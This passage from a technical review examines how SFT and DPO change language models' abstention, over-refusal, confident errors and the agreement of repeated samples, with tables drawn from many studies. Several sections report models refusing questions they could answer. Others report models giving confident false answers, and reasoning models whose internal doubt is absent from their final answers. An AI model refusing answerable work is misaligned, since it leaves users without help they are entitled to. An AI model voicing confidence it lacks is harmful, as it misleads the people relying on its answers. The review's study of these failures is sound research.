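If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 50% confidence threshold for answering fits a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a 90% threshold fits a penalty of 9 points. No finite penalty justifies a threshold of 100%. A high threshold may suit a medical assistant better than a quiz program.

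In SFT experiments with ten thresholds, Cheng and colleagues found that a higher threshold led to fewer correct answers, more refusals and a higher combined total of correct answers and correct refusals. They concluded that a high threshold makes a model more truthful. Part of this gain probably comes from the measure itself, because a refusal counts as correct on more test questions when the threshold is higher.

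The team also trained a single model whose threshold users can adjust without retraining. Each training question began with a stated confidence level, which users can change to make the model answer more freely. The training data combined labels from all ten thresholds with a set in which every reply was a refusal. On TriviaQA, at the model's strictest normal setting, 27.36% of its replies were correct answers and 48.55% were right refusals, close to the results of ordinary SFT.

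The labels also have to come from the model being trained. The team trained Llama-2-7b-chat with labels based on which questions two other models could answer, and trained a larger Llama model with labels based on its own answers. All four rows show SFT results as percentages of TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Source of labels | Correct | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
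| Llama-2-7b-chat | Itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7B | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Baichuan2-7B | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Itself | 57.78 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 8.66 |

With Baichuan's labels, the model declined about four-fifths of the questions it could answer. Both borrowed datasets contained many "unknown" labels, so the result reflects both mismatched labels and extra refusals. Either way, a developer who uses a ready-made "I don't know" dataset risks training a model to decline questions it can answer.

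The larger model wrongly declined fewer questions, partly because it could answer more questions correctly. To get that result, the team had to ignore a standard rule, which is to keep the saved version of the model with the lowest validation loss. Versions chosen that way tended to decline many questions that the model could answer correctly.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

A threshold may give opposite labels to questions that the model represents in almost the same way. Zhu and colleagues give the example of asking which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, then asking the same about Chicago Rockford International Airport. A model that answers "Chicago" both times is right about O'Hare and wrong about Rockford, so training rewards it for answering the first question and for saying "I don't know" to the second. They compared the model's internal representations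 of questions and found many near-duplicates with opposite labels. They argue that these conflicts make a model decline questions it could have answered.

They studied SFT, but DPO could make the problem worse. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and 60% of them carry the label "unknown". Treat all refusals as one reply and all answers as another. SFT that fits the labels exactly makes the model refuse each question 60% of the time. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum when the odds of refusal have grown by a factor of

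$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 that factor is about 58, and the refusal rate rises from 60% to about 99%. In a neighbouring group where 40% of the labels are "unknown", the refusal rate falls from 40% to about 1%. A small difference in the labels would determine whether the model nearly always answers or nearly always refuses. Real training stops well before this point, but the calculation shows how DPO could produce uneven refusal across questions that look similar to a user.

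Zhu and colleagues identify another conflict, which arises because models change during training while their labels stay fixed. They briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered reliably and then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The probability of the correct answer rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. The fixed labels would still have trained the model to decline those questions. However, the probability can rise without the model becoming able to answer reliably, so the figure overstates how many labels had become wrong.

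As a remedy, the team first drops "unknown" questions on which the model improves during the brief training run. From the rest, the team keeps those on which the model is least certain, judging by how much its ten sampled answers differ. This is likely to remove questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer.

On TriviaQA, training Llama-2-7b-chat on filtered instead of unfiltered labels reduced its wrong answers from 18.3% to 12.9% of all questions. Correct answers also fell, from 41.3% to 38.5%. The model therefore refused about 49% of questions instead of 40%, although the paper presents the method as a fix for over-refusal.

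The claim rests on a combined score, which works out as

$$\text{correct} - \text{wrong} \times \frac{\text{correct before training}}{\text{wrong before training}}$$

This model's score rose from 19.7 to 23.3, with each wrong answer offsetting about 1.17 correct ones. The model did not refuse less often, but its refusals better matched the questions it would have got wrong, since the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from 69% to 75%.

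### Whether abstention carries over to held-out questions

On Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues found that DPO produced 5.0 points more correct answers than SFT but 8.4 points fewer correct refusals, so the total fell from 69.92% to 66.51%. On TriviaQA, the same shift had raised the total. The team thinks the total fell because preference training encourages the model to answer. A simple explanation for the different outcomes is that the model knew only 24.65% of Natural Questions by the ten-out-of-ten rule, so being more willing to answer led it to attempt more questions it didn't know.

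The total score is a poor guide to which model is better on this set. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 75.35%, while the best trained model scored 72.30%. Someone who wanted answers would reasonably prefer the DPO model.

Abstention carried over very well to the ALCUNA benchmark, whose questions are about artificial entities that no model can have read about. The SFT model declined 98.01% of the questions and the DPO model 98.08%, so the DPO model's greater tendency to answer did not extend to them. Even the original model declined 91.67% when the prompt gave that option. Models seem to detect that an entity is unfamiliar more easily than they detect that their recall of a familiar one is unreliable.

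Results from Zhu and colleagues are much less encouraging. They used SFT with unfiltered labels to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to abstain on TriviaQA, then tested it on Natural Questions. Before training, the model answered all the questions and got 40.3% right. After training, it declined 57% of them and got 40.2% of the rest right. Refusing at random would have produced nearly the same result. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of its answers rose from 67% to 77%, so the model had learned to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, but only on the kind of questions it was trained on.

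Damage to the model's recall may have hidden some real selectivity. When the team trained the same model on TriviaQA answers without "I don't know" replies, its accuracy on the Natural Questions it attempted fell to 30%. Llama-2-7b-chat did better than Llama 3, with its accuracy on the Natural Questions it still answered rising from 29% to 37% after abstention training.

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) tested abstention after DPO more directly. They took 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had GPT-3.5 write a plausible wrong answer to each. Their preference data ranked the correct answer first, an abstention (an empty reply) second, and the wrong answer last. This ranking matches the show's scoring, in which contestants lose money for wrong answers but not for staying silent.

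To check whether the model was right to abstain on a held-out question, the researchers made it answer anyway and checked the answer. In an experiment with Llama-7B, standard DPO quickly taught the model not to abstain. A variant that chose the most informative pairs made the model abstain modestly more often when its answer would have been wrong. There was little over-refusal with any method, since the model abstained at most a couple of percent of the time when its answer would have been right, but it rarely abstained at all.

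The data help to explain this, because the ranking was the same for every question, whether or not the model knew the answer. If each ranking supplies all its possible pairs, abstention is preferred in one pair and rejected in another on every question. The labels then don't show which questions the model can't answer, so it would have to infer this from how it processes the two answers. Cheng and colleagues put this information into the labels by first testing which questions the model could answer.

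The model may still have had a usable signal that it did not know an answer. Mehta and colleagues measured how much the model's log-probabilities varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. Across 20,560 test questions, the variation was greatest for wrong answers. Standard DPO on the fixed ranking did not teach the model to use this signal to abstain.

Abstention was harder to learn from on-policy pairs, in which the model writes its own responses during training. In further experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B abstained less often on questions they would have got wrong when trained on these pairs than when trained on ready-made ones. The researchers attribute this to no longer being able to put an abstention into each comparison. If a model seldom writes an empty reply, the judge has few chances to prefer one. On-policy pairs have advantages elsewhere, but a developer who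 relies on them to teach abstention has to make sure that some include it.

### DPO combined with other losses

Many systems search for documents and put the results in the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then answer from memory or from the retrieved text, and it should abstain only when neither provides the answer. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs on this principle in *Divide-Then-Align*. They tested the model's memory by sampling answers without documents, and had GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained the answer.

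If either source was adequate, the correct answer was the chosen response, and the rejected responses included "I don't know". If neither was adequate, "I don't know" was the chosen response, and the rejected responses were wrong answers and also the correct answer, because the researchers did not want to reward lucky guesses. The training loss combined DPO, an SFT term and a term that trained the model to classify which sources were adequate.

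The starting model was a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to handle irrelevant documents. The table shows the results on 3,000 test questions from three datasets after the team removed parts of the loss. The refusal rates are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Training | All questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly | Attempted answers that were correct |
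|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 0% | 70.2% | 46.2% |
| All three losses | 36% | 65.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Without DPO | 62% | 78.6% | 38.8% | 67.8% |
| Without the SFT term | 2% | 3.5% | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Without the classification term | 34% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

Here, as in the TriviaQA experiment, SFT without DPO made the model refuse too much. Adding DPO cut refusals from 62% to 36% of all questions and recovered most of the lost correct answers. DPO without the SFT term barely taught the model to abstain and made its answers less accurate than the starting model's. The full method still made the model more conservative than the starting model, which never abstained.

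The model never abstained when the training data had no questions with "I don't know" as the chosen response. Its performance on abstention improved as the share of such questions rose from 10% to 70%, but above 70% it declined to answer too often.

The choice of rejected responses had a less obvious effect. With all the wrong answers removed from the pairs, the model declined 38.5% of unanswerable questions, down from 65.0%, but its abstentions were more reliable, with 80.6% of them falling on unanswerable questions, up from 61.7%. A developer can therefore make a model more or less conservative without changing which questions call for a refusal.

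### How abstention changes from one training stage to the next

The experiments above used data designed to teach abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines how general-purpose training affects abstention. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as ones that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary facts or have no known answer. Any model should abstain on these questions, whatever it has memorised. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

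The researchers tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, at a temperature of 0.8. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to abstain on more of the unanswerable questions after SFT and again after DPO, and its answers to other questions also tended to become more accurate. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it abstain less. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this pattern.

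DPO was among the stages that increased abstention in a full modern training recipe, but it reduced abstention in the TriviaQA and retrieval experiments. The starting points explain much of this difference. SFT on thousands of "I don't know" replies produces a model that refuses too much, while general SFT produces one that still answers many impossible questions. Across the models tested on the benchmark, most abstentions were on questions that called for them, so the results don't suggest that the extra abstentions were on answerable questions.

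The main exception was questions that leave out a necessary fact, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that doesn't give the dog's weight. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during SFT and ended up worse than in the base model. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If so, adding more might help, but the experiment did not test this.

Training models to reason at length also reduced abstention. Two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. They often made up facts missing from the question. Their reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so some of the failure came from leaving that doubt out of the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models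 encode internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this.

A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both the reasoning models and the chat models do so. If a later training stage undoes some of the abstention learned through DPO, developers can therefore recover part of it without retraining, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

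### Leaving out doubtful claims

A model can also abstain from answering part of a question, so Kirichenko and colleagues counted some partial answers as abstentions. In a long reply such as a biography, the model can leave out the claims it is least sure of. Tian and colleagues (2023), cited by Cheng and colleagues, used DPO to train models on preferences for factual accuracy. Preference pairs of this kind can teach a model to write less, even if none of them contains a refusal.

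Whether they do so depends on how the developer scores the responses. Suppose one biography makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, and another makes 10, of which 9 are true. The shorter one ranks higher by the share of true claims, 90% to 70%, but the longer one ranks higher by the number of true claims. If the developer gives one point for each true claim and subtracts *c* points for each false one, the scores are 14 − 6*c* and 9 − *c*. They are equal when *c* is 1, and any larger penalty favors the shorter biography.

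If the shorter response wins in most pairs, DPO may teach the model to be brief rather than careful about facts, because length is easy to detect in any response, while recognizing truth depends on the model's knowledge. DPO could also magnify the imbalance in the data, as it can with refusals. A model trained this way might omit facts even when it has high confidence in them, a form of over-refusal that a count of refusals would miss.

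The retrieval experiments measured a similar trade-off for whole answers. When Sun and colleagues left the wrong answers out of their pairs, the model answered 68.5% of answerable questions correctly, and 53.8% of its attempted answers were right. Putting the wrong answers back lowered the first figure by 4.8 points and raised the second by 11.7, a trade many users would accept. Removing DPO from the loss then made the model even more cautious, which reduced the share of answerable questions it answered correctly by another 24.9 points and raised the accuracy of its attempted answers by only 2.3 points.

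Automatic grading can distort this comparison. Cheng et al. and Sun et al. both marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Earlier research had found that this method agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, but it gives full credit to a reply that lists three possible dates if one of them is right. If training makes a model give only one date, its score can fall without any loss of knowledge.

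## Whether repeated samples agree after preference tuning

DPO could lower the agreement between repeated samples by making a model refuse some questions in only some samples, or raise it by concentrating probability on one reply. A literature search found no experiment that sampled answers to held-out questions before and after DPO and traced a fall in agreement to refusals. The abstention experiments used greedy decoding, so they can't show whether repeated samples agree. The closest studies either count refusals over repeated samples or compare how varied a model's replies are at each training stage.

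### Measures of agreement

Suppose a model replies to one question ten times. Six replies are refusals, three give the same date, and one gives a different date.

| Measure | How it works | Result for these ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | Size of the largest group of matching replies, divided by the number of replies | 60% |
| Pairwise agreement | Chance that two of the replies, picked at random, match | 40% |
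| Semantic entropy | Group the replies by meaning, then compute −Σ *s* log *s* over each group's share *s* | 0.90 (one group gives 0, ten groups give 2.30) |
| Mean refusal rate | Share of replies that refuse, averaged over questions | 60% |
| Majority refusal rate | Share of questions on which more than half of the replies refuse | Counts as refused |
| Strict refusal rate | Share of questions on which every reply refuses | Does not count |

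*LUMOS* (2026) applies the first measure to multiple-choice questions, using one greedy answer and ten sampled at temperature 1. Larsen uses the same calculation for replies to harmful requests. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) computes entropy over fixed categories (two opposing stances and refusal). Halloran (2025) defines the three refusal rates in *MCP Safety Training*.

The first three measures do not depend on whether an answer is right. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives an example in which a model picked the same wrong option in all eight samples before standard DPO and in all eight afterwards.

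Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. If it refuses a question half the time, the most common choice accounts for 62% of ten samples on average, and 75% of two samples, because random replies often split unevenly. Measured agreement also depends on how the evaluator groups replies. "I can't help with that" and "I'm not sure" count as the same answer if all refusals are grouped together, but as different answers if replies are grouped by wording.

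### From a chance of refusal to a rate of agreement

If a model refuses a question with probability *p*, two independent samples make the same choice when both refuse or both answer, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

| Chance of refusal | Two samples make the same choice | More than half of ten samples refuse | All ten samples refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.01% | nearly 0% |
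| 0.4 | 52% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 98% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement is the same at refusal probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so you can't tell from agreement alone whether a model usually answers or usually refuses. The strict rate does distinguish the two, but a model that refuses a harmful request nine times in ten passes the strict test only about a third of the time.

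A rise in *p* from 0 to 0.4 can lower agreement even while the answers improve. Suppose that before tuning, a model always answers a question, giving the correct date half the time and one particular wrong date the other half. After tuning, it refuses 40% of the time, gives the correct date 54% of the time and gives the wrong one 6% of the time. The chance that two samples agree on whether to refuse falls from 100% to 52%, and the chance that they match in content falls from 50% to 46%.

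If the wrong answers had been a different date each time, the result would be the reverse. Content agreement would have started at about 25% and risen to 45%, because refusals that match each other would have replaced wrong dates that did not. To separate the two effects, let *A* be the chance that two samples match in content, given that both are answers. Counting all refusals as one reply, total agreement is

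$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 A$$

In the first version of the example, *A* rises from 0.50 to 0.82, so the answers have become more alike and refusals account for the whole fall. A study would need to measure *p* and *A* for each question before and after DPO to attribute a change in agreement to refusals.

### Refusals across ten or twenty samples

Halloran's experiment comes nearest to testing whether repeated samples agree after DPO. Halloran applied DPO to open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using preference pairs in which the chosen response was a fixed refusal message for harmful requests and correct completion for harmless ones. Halloran then drew ten samples for each of 115 held-out harmful requests. Before DPO, the mean refusal rate averaged 4.1 times the strict rate, and the majority rate averaged 3 times the strict rate. After DPO, these ratios were 3.83 and 2.7.

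If every request had drawn either ten refusals or none, all three rates would have been equal. Only about 24% of refusals come from requests that drew ten refusals in a model with a ratio of 4.1, compared with 26% in a model with a ratio of 3.83. The inconsistency was therefore present before this round of DPO and changed little during it.

Nearly all of the starting models, however, had already gone through RLHF, DPO or another form of reinforcement learning, or had learned from a model that had. The comparison shows that one more round of DPO did not create the inconsistency, but earlier tuning could have contributed to it. The ratios are also averages across models, so refusals may have become less consistent in some of them. The paper's average strict rates are hard to reconcile with the improvement it reports after DPO, so the ratios are safer to use.

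Larsen's data also show the effect of temperature. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received more than one label across five samples at the same temperature. The last column gives the share of all replies that were refusals.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Replies that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
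| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Qwen 3 8B refused most often but was the least consistent model at the two lowest temperatures. Gemma refused least often and was the most consistent at every temperature. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model that refuses more often is not necessarily more consistent.

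Larsen found that, within each model, requests with more helpful replies had less stable labels. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself. These models refuse most harmful requests almost every time, so a request that receives any helpful replies has usually received refusals too.

Labelling errors inflate all the figures. Two judging models labelled replies from the same two models and agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement). Across all 20 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's labels varied on 32% of requests and the other's on 27.3%. A single wrong label is enough to make a steady request look unsteady, so a judge that mislabelled 1% of replies at random would make 18% of steady requests look unsteady over 20 samples. Real labelling errors probably cluster on borderline replies, which would make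 the distortion smaller.

### Consistency through constant refusal

A model that refuses a question every time gets a perfect consistency score on it. Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, encountered this problem when they tested chatbots on 13 topics about North Korea in March 2024. They asked about each topic five times and classified each reply as true, false, uncertain or a refusal. The consistency score was 1 divided by the number of reply types that appeared, so one refusal alongside four matching answers lowered the score from 1 to 0.5. Google's Gemini scored 0.92 in English while refusing 40% of the time, and the researchers attribute the high score largely to the refusals.

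Seven of the topics were false rumours, such as the discovery of a unicorn lair. Gemini refused these 57.1% of the time in both English and Korean, but its consistency was 1.00 in English and 0.50 in Korean.

A score of 1.00 means that each rumour drew a single type of reply. The English figures therefore imply that Gemini refused four rumours all five times and answered the other three all five times, two of them correctly. The refusal rate was the same in Korean, but the typical rumour drew about two types of reply. Korean speakers would therefore often have seen the outcome change from one try to the next, as with question C at the start of this account, while English speakers would have seen the consistent answers or refusals of questions A and B.

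The study did not compare training stages, so it can't show what caused either pattern.

### Tuned and base models on questions of value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that tuning made models less consistent. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial, like euthanasia, and some not, like Thanksgiving. Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions across related questions on one topic and, except for Llama 3, across paraphrases of one question. On related questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model was about 60% more consistent than its tuned version. Offering "I don't know" as an option made models slightly more consistent.

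Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options rather than drawing repeated samples. The two approaches can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 under one wording of a question and 0.45 under another. The two distributions are nearly the same, so the model looks consistent, although two samples for either wording agree only about half the time. Now suppose a tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 under the first wording and 0.05 under the second. Two samples for the same wording agree about 90% of the time, but the two distributions are almost opposites. Base models might therefore score well when probabilities are compared partly because they give the answer options similar probabilities on every question.

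*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested repeated samples directly and found that, for most models, they agreed more after alignment training. The study drew ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9, inferred from each which values the model had put first, and compared the rankings. The rankings matched better on everyday moral dilemmas than on broader social questions.

Training on narrow preferences can also make a model's answers more varied. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that put over 95% of its probability on a single answer to eight of nine political questions. Its two fine-tuned versions spread their probability more widely, though their fine-tuning included nothing about politics.

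### Replies that become more alike

The evidence that DPO itself makes replies more alike comes mainly from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Liu sampled ten replies per question at temperature 1.0 and grouped replies whose wording overlapped enough. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a tuned model gave ten versions of the same answer, that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it gave the popular misquotation in some replies and the historical version in others.

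All ten replies to a question fell into a single group for 1.0% of 200 questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and for 28.5% with the tuned version. Qwen's developers did not publish a version between SFT and preference tuning, so Liu could not tell which stage caused the change and repeated the test on two families of open models with published intermediate versions.

| Stage | Zephyr: questions with one group | Zephyr: groups per question | Tülu 3: questions with one group | Tülu 3: groups per question |
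|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| After preference tuning | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Zephyr's last stage was DPO, and Tülu 3's was DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse, but the table supports a weaker claim. For Zephyr, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, and SFT reduced the number of groups about as much as DPO did (0.65 and 0.62). Tülu 3's replies were slightly more varied after the last stage than after SFT. Some DPO recipes do seem to make replies more alike, but the effect is small in these two families, and other stages can also cause it.

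A separate measurement of token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, shows a clearer change. Entropy fell from 1.175 in a base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, equivalent to choosing among about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens. DPO accounted for most of the fall. But token entropy measures how uncertain the model is at each step along one reply, not whether separate replies agree. Two replies can differ in their first few words and then both continue with near certainty. For example, a reply that opens with "I'm not sure" and one that opens with a date might each have low token entropy.

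The size of Liu's effect depends heavily on the method. On 50 questions, the share whose replies all fell into a single group was 32% when Liu cut replies off at 40 tokens and 8% at 200 tokens. On the full set of 790 questions, it was 40% when replies were grouped by wording and 79% when they were grouped by a text-similarity model. Only 19% of the replies matched by the similarity model implied each other according to a model trained to detect logical implication, although this is a strict test for long answers. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Mistral-7B's replies formed a single group on 1.0% of questions in one experiment and on 63.3% in another, which used fewer questions and a stricter matching rule that should have lowered the figure.

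Liu did not count refusals separately, so a question that always got the same refusal would look the same as one that always got the same answer. Some of the homogenisation could therefore be repeated refusals.

### Steadier success on problems with right answers

On reasoning problems, samples can agree more just because the model succeeds more often. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to solve problems by writing formal logic programs for a solver to check. For DPO, they paired complete, correct attempts with ones that failed or had weak formal support. They then sampled four attempts at each of 7,254 problems. They measured stability as the share of problems solved at least once that the model solved all four times.

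| Model size | Starting model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.1% | 89.6% | 91.9% |
| 9 billion | 86.3% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| 27 billion | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% |

DPO improved on SFT at every size, but SFT supplied most of the gain in the two smaller models. Much of the gain follows from better accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 85.6% to 96.0% after SFT and 97.0% after DPO. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, those figures would raise the chance of four correct attempts from 54% to 85% and then 89%. The observed rates were 64%, 89% and 92%.

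A refusal counts as a failed attempt, so a model that started refusing occasionally would have become less stable. Ganguly and colleagues found no sign of such a loss in stability. This is evidence against the idea that DPO makes replies erratic in general, though these problems have checkable answers and none of the preference pairs trained the models to refuse.

The result was different for Flan-T5-Large, an older and smaller model. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that a DPO step barely changed the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but clearly raised its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts at temperature 0.7. The paper interprets this as greater variety, which can raise the ten-attempt success rate without changing the one-attempt rate. A model that always solves the same 40% of problems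 and never solves the rest has a 40% success rate with either one attempt or ten. A model that has a 40% chance of solving every problem has the same success rate on one attempt, but a 99.4% chance of at least one success in ten. The second model is more useful to someone who can check the answers and keep the best, but it is far less consistent.

### Errors that repeat

Higher agreement is harmful when the repeated answer is false. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions under greedy decoding. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

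| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 13% |

Every stage made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect answers. From SFT to DPO, confident correct answers rose by about 60% and confident errors by about 140%. A user who trusted only confident answers would therefore have had many more to use after DPO, but a larger share of them would have been false.

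The same paper's comparison of Zephyr after SFT (13 confident errors) and after DPO (655) is misleading, because the SFT model wrote full sentences, and ordinary words with several good alternatives lowered its average probability below the 95% threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT model had 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

Human checkers confirmed that 493 of 500 confident errors, taken from five tuned models, were real falsehoods rather than refusals that the software had marked as errors. In these cases the models should have abstained but answered anyway, which is the opposite of conservative behaviour.

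Many confident errors recur when the model is sampled again. Huang and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 0.7 for confident errors from two ordinary tuned models. The same false answer persisted for 68.4% of the errors in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1.0, these rates fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, mostly because the replies varied more. The correct answer seldom replaced the false one. The team did not test the models before and after DPO, so the results don't show whether DPO made confident errors more likely to recur.

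This repetition removes a common warning sign of wrong answers, because semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples give the same answer, true or false. On base models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 78% of the time. On tuned models the figure was 51%, about chance.

Telling one tuned model to reply "I do not know" when unsure did not solve the problem either. The model made 5.6% fewer confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. It abstained mainly on questions it could have answered.

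The number of confident errors depends on how much DPO a model receives. A single pass through the preference data barely changed the count for an already tuned Mistral-7B, from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. When the team capped the margin in the loss, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy did not fall. This supports the idea that the margin's continued growth causes the extra errors, at least in training runs much longer than usual. The exact counts need some caution because the paper gives different totals for the same base model in different experiments, such as 38 and 63 for Llama 3.1 8B.

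### How training can push agreement both ways

These findings are compatible because a model's answers can become more alike while its refusals become less predictable. In the formula for total agreement, *A* describes the answers and *p* the refusals. If DPO raises *A* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *p* from 0 to 0.4, total agreement falls from 50% to 45%. If it instead raises *A* to 0.8 and *p* to 0.95, total agreement rises to 90%, almost entirely because the model now usually refuses.

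The DPO loss can make repeated samples either more or less alike. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described makes them more alike by moving probability towards whatever the model already favoured. In Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model, the preference pairs lost probability. If that lost probability is spread across many different responses, samples become less alike.

Developers can also choose preference pairs to make repeated samples vary more or agree more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes pairs whose chosen response is a set of varied wordings and whose rejected response is a repetitive set. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization instead rewards answers that recur across samples.

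Training that steadily raises a model's refusal rate can first lower the agreement between samples and then raise it. Suppose a model refuses a question 2% of the time, so that two samples make the same choice 96% of the time. Training that multiplies the odds of refusal by 50 brings the refusal rate to about 50% and agreement down to 50%. If further training brings the odds to 1,000 times their original value, the refusal rate reaches 95% and agreement recovers to 91%. Two developers who used the same data and loss but stopped at these two points would report very different effects on consistency.

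The change in agreement depends on the refusal rate before training as well as on where training stops. A second question, which the same model refuses 30% of the time before training, starts with 58% agreement. Multiplying its odds of refusal by 50 raises the refusal rate to 96% and agreement to 91%. The same increase in odds makes refusal harder to predict on the first question and easier to predict on the second. Average agreement over the two questions falls only from 77% to 71%, so a study that reported just the average would miss most of the change.

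## Training and decoding methods that make refusals steadier

Ordinary DPO changes the agreement between samples only as a side effect, but several newer methods train for it directly. These methods take their target from the model's own replies, so they tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often. This makes refusals more accurate only where the model's usual choice was right.

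### Preferring the commonest answer

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned majority voting into preference pairs. Voting works when mistakes are scattered. A model that gets a sum wrong tends to reach a different wrong total each time, so a total that recurs is more likely to be right. One round of the method goes like this:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem at temperature 0.7 and extract their final answers.
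2. Count the votes for each answer, and drop the problem if the commonest answer has fewer than half of them.
3. Mark a solution with the commonest answer as chosen and one with the rarest answer as rejected.
4. Give the pair a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by the number of samples. If the votes split 5, 2 and 1, the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.
5. Train with DPO plus an SFT term, multiplying both by the weight. The current model serves as the reference model.
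6. Start again with the trained model and require a larger majority.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The mathematics results are for the Llama 3 8B base model. The results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, are for the Instruct version, which was trained on the test puzzles without their solutions.

| Test | Decoding | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Greedy | 41.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 |
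| GSM8K | Majority of eight | 51.8 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Greedy | 14.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| MATH | Majority of eight | 18.2 | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Greedy | 11.6 | 17.0 | 18.1 |

The training did not use known correct answers, but the final scores with greedy decoding on the two mathematics tests were within a point of those from a similar method that did. The most common answer's share of the vote also rose in each round on all three tests.

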